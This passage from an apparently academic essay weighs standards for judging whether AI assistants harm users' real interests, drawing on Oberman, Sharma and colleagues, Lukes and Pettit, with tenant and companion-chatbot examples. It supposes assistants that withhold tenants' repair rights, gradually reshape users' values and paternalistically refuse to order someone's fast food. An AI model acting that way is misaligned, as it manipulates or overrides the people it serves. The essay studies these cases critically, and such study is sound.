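In his model of growing reliance, Oberman judges the result by the aims the person had at the start, so an advisor can't justify a bad result by changing what the person wants. This standard suits a model that holds those aims fixed, but it would be too rigid as a general test of real interests. Suppose a tenant at first wants only to avoid trouble with the county, and honest advice leads her to care more about her child's asthma. Judged by her initial aims, a quarrel with the county over damp would still be a loss.

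Sharma and colleagues appeal to authentic values, the deeper principles that guide a person across many situations, as opposed to passing preferences. They hold that each person must discover these values for themselves. Their standard is more flexible than Oberman's because it allows people to change. It also avoids treating every kind of dependence as harm, since someone who uses satellite navigation and forgets how to steer by the stars has not lost touch with what matters to them.

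This resembles a sense of interests that Lukes described in 2005, in which a person's interests include the long-term goals by which they judge their own desires. On that view, people can prefer a life that they recognise is bad for them. These deeper goals are hard to identify because transcripts seldom show them. Asking users would help, but a system that had gradually changed someone's values would probably also have changed their answer. And if people have to discover their values for themselves, it is unclear what authority a researcher would have to call someone's value judgement inauthentic when that person disagrees.

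### Whether to drop the idea

One reason for dropping real interests is the risk of paternalism, which is greater with AI because developers can act on an investigator's description of people's interests. If a report concludes that users have a real interest in eating less sugar, a developer could train the next model to steer millions of people that way. Lukes suggests one safeguard when he asks whether justified paternalism, such as a law requiring seat belts, is perhaps still domination, though excusable. If an assistant refused to order Alice's fast food, the refusal might be good for her, but someone would still be exercising power over her. Saying that the refusal served her real interest would make it easy to forget that somebody chose it.

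Another reason is that claims about real interests may be impossible to refute. *Lukes on power* (2010) quotes Lukes insisting in 1974 that they rest on "empirically supportable and refutable hypotheses", so the investigator should state beforehand what result would refute the claim. The county might announce that it will clear the assistant if fewer than 5 in 100 tenants who did not file regret their choice after hearing the law explained, and inspectors find no extra damp. If 30 in 100 regret it, the assistant is not cleared, but the investigator still has to accept the answer of the 70 who stood by their decision.

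A weaker standard would leave interests out. It would test only whether the system influenced people through false claims, hidden sponsors or withheld information, and whether they could find out, object, and get the outcome changed without too great a burden. Oberman's measure of a person's guarantee has a similar basis. He draws on the philosopher Philip Pettit's idea that people are unfree when they are subject to someone's arbitrary will, even if that person never imposes it.

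One advantage of this standard is that much of the evidence is in logs and rules. People who disagree about the good life can also often agree that hiding a sponsor is wrong. The standard works for political opinions too, because an investigator would not have to guess what a voter would have thought without chatbots.

A test based on withheld information cannot fully replace the idea of interests, because deciding what counts as withheld requires some view of what matters to people. The assistant leaves out many facts, such as who made the boiler, but leaving out the right to a repair is serious because tenants have a stake in living somewhere dry. A right to object also does little for someone who sees nothing to object to, which is the situation the third face describes. All 100 tenants the adviser questioned could have filed a claim.

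Honest influence can also do harm. Suppose the assistant accurately tells tenants that repairs take a year, mentions their entitlements, and explains how to complain. Many decide that complaining is not worth the trouble, so the county saves money and their children become ill from breathing mould all winter. The assistant's influence would still meet the weaker standard.

An investigator should therefore keep the part of real interests that concerns basic needs. An inspector with a damp meter gets the same reading however many people in the county use AI and however satisfied the tenants are. Basic needs are the best measure of harm where health, shelter or safety is at stake, though showing that the assistant contributed requires a comparison. For other wants, the investigator should use the weaker standard, with the regret test as a check when independent information is available. The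 investigator should drop the idea that beneath what people say is a single true want that an expert could uncover. None of the proposals from alignment research provides a way to identify such a want, and AI removes much of the evidence that might have helped.

This means accepting some changes that an investigator may dislike. Suppose a woman has come to prefer evenings with a companion chatbot to evenings with friends. She is healthy, knows how the company makes its money, and went a month without the chatbot before choosing to return to it. A comparison with similar people might show that the chatbot changed what she wants. To call the change harmful, the investigator would have to argue openly that human companionship is a basic need and that she lacks such companionship.
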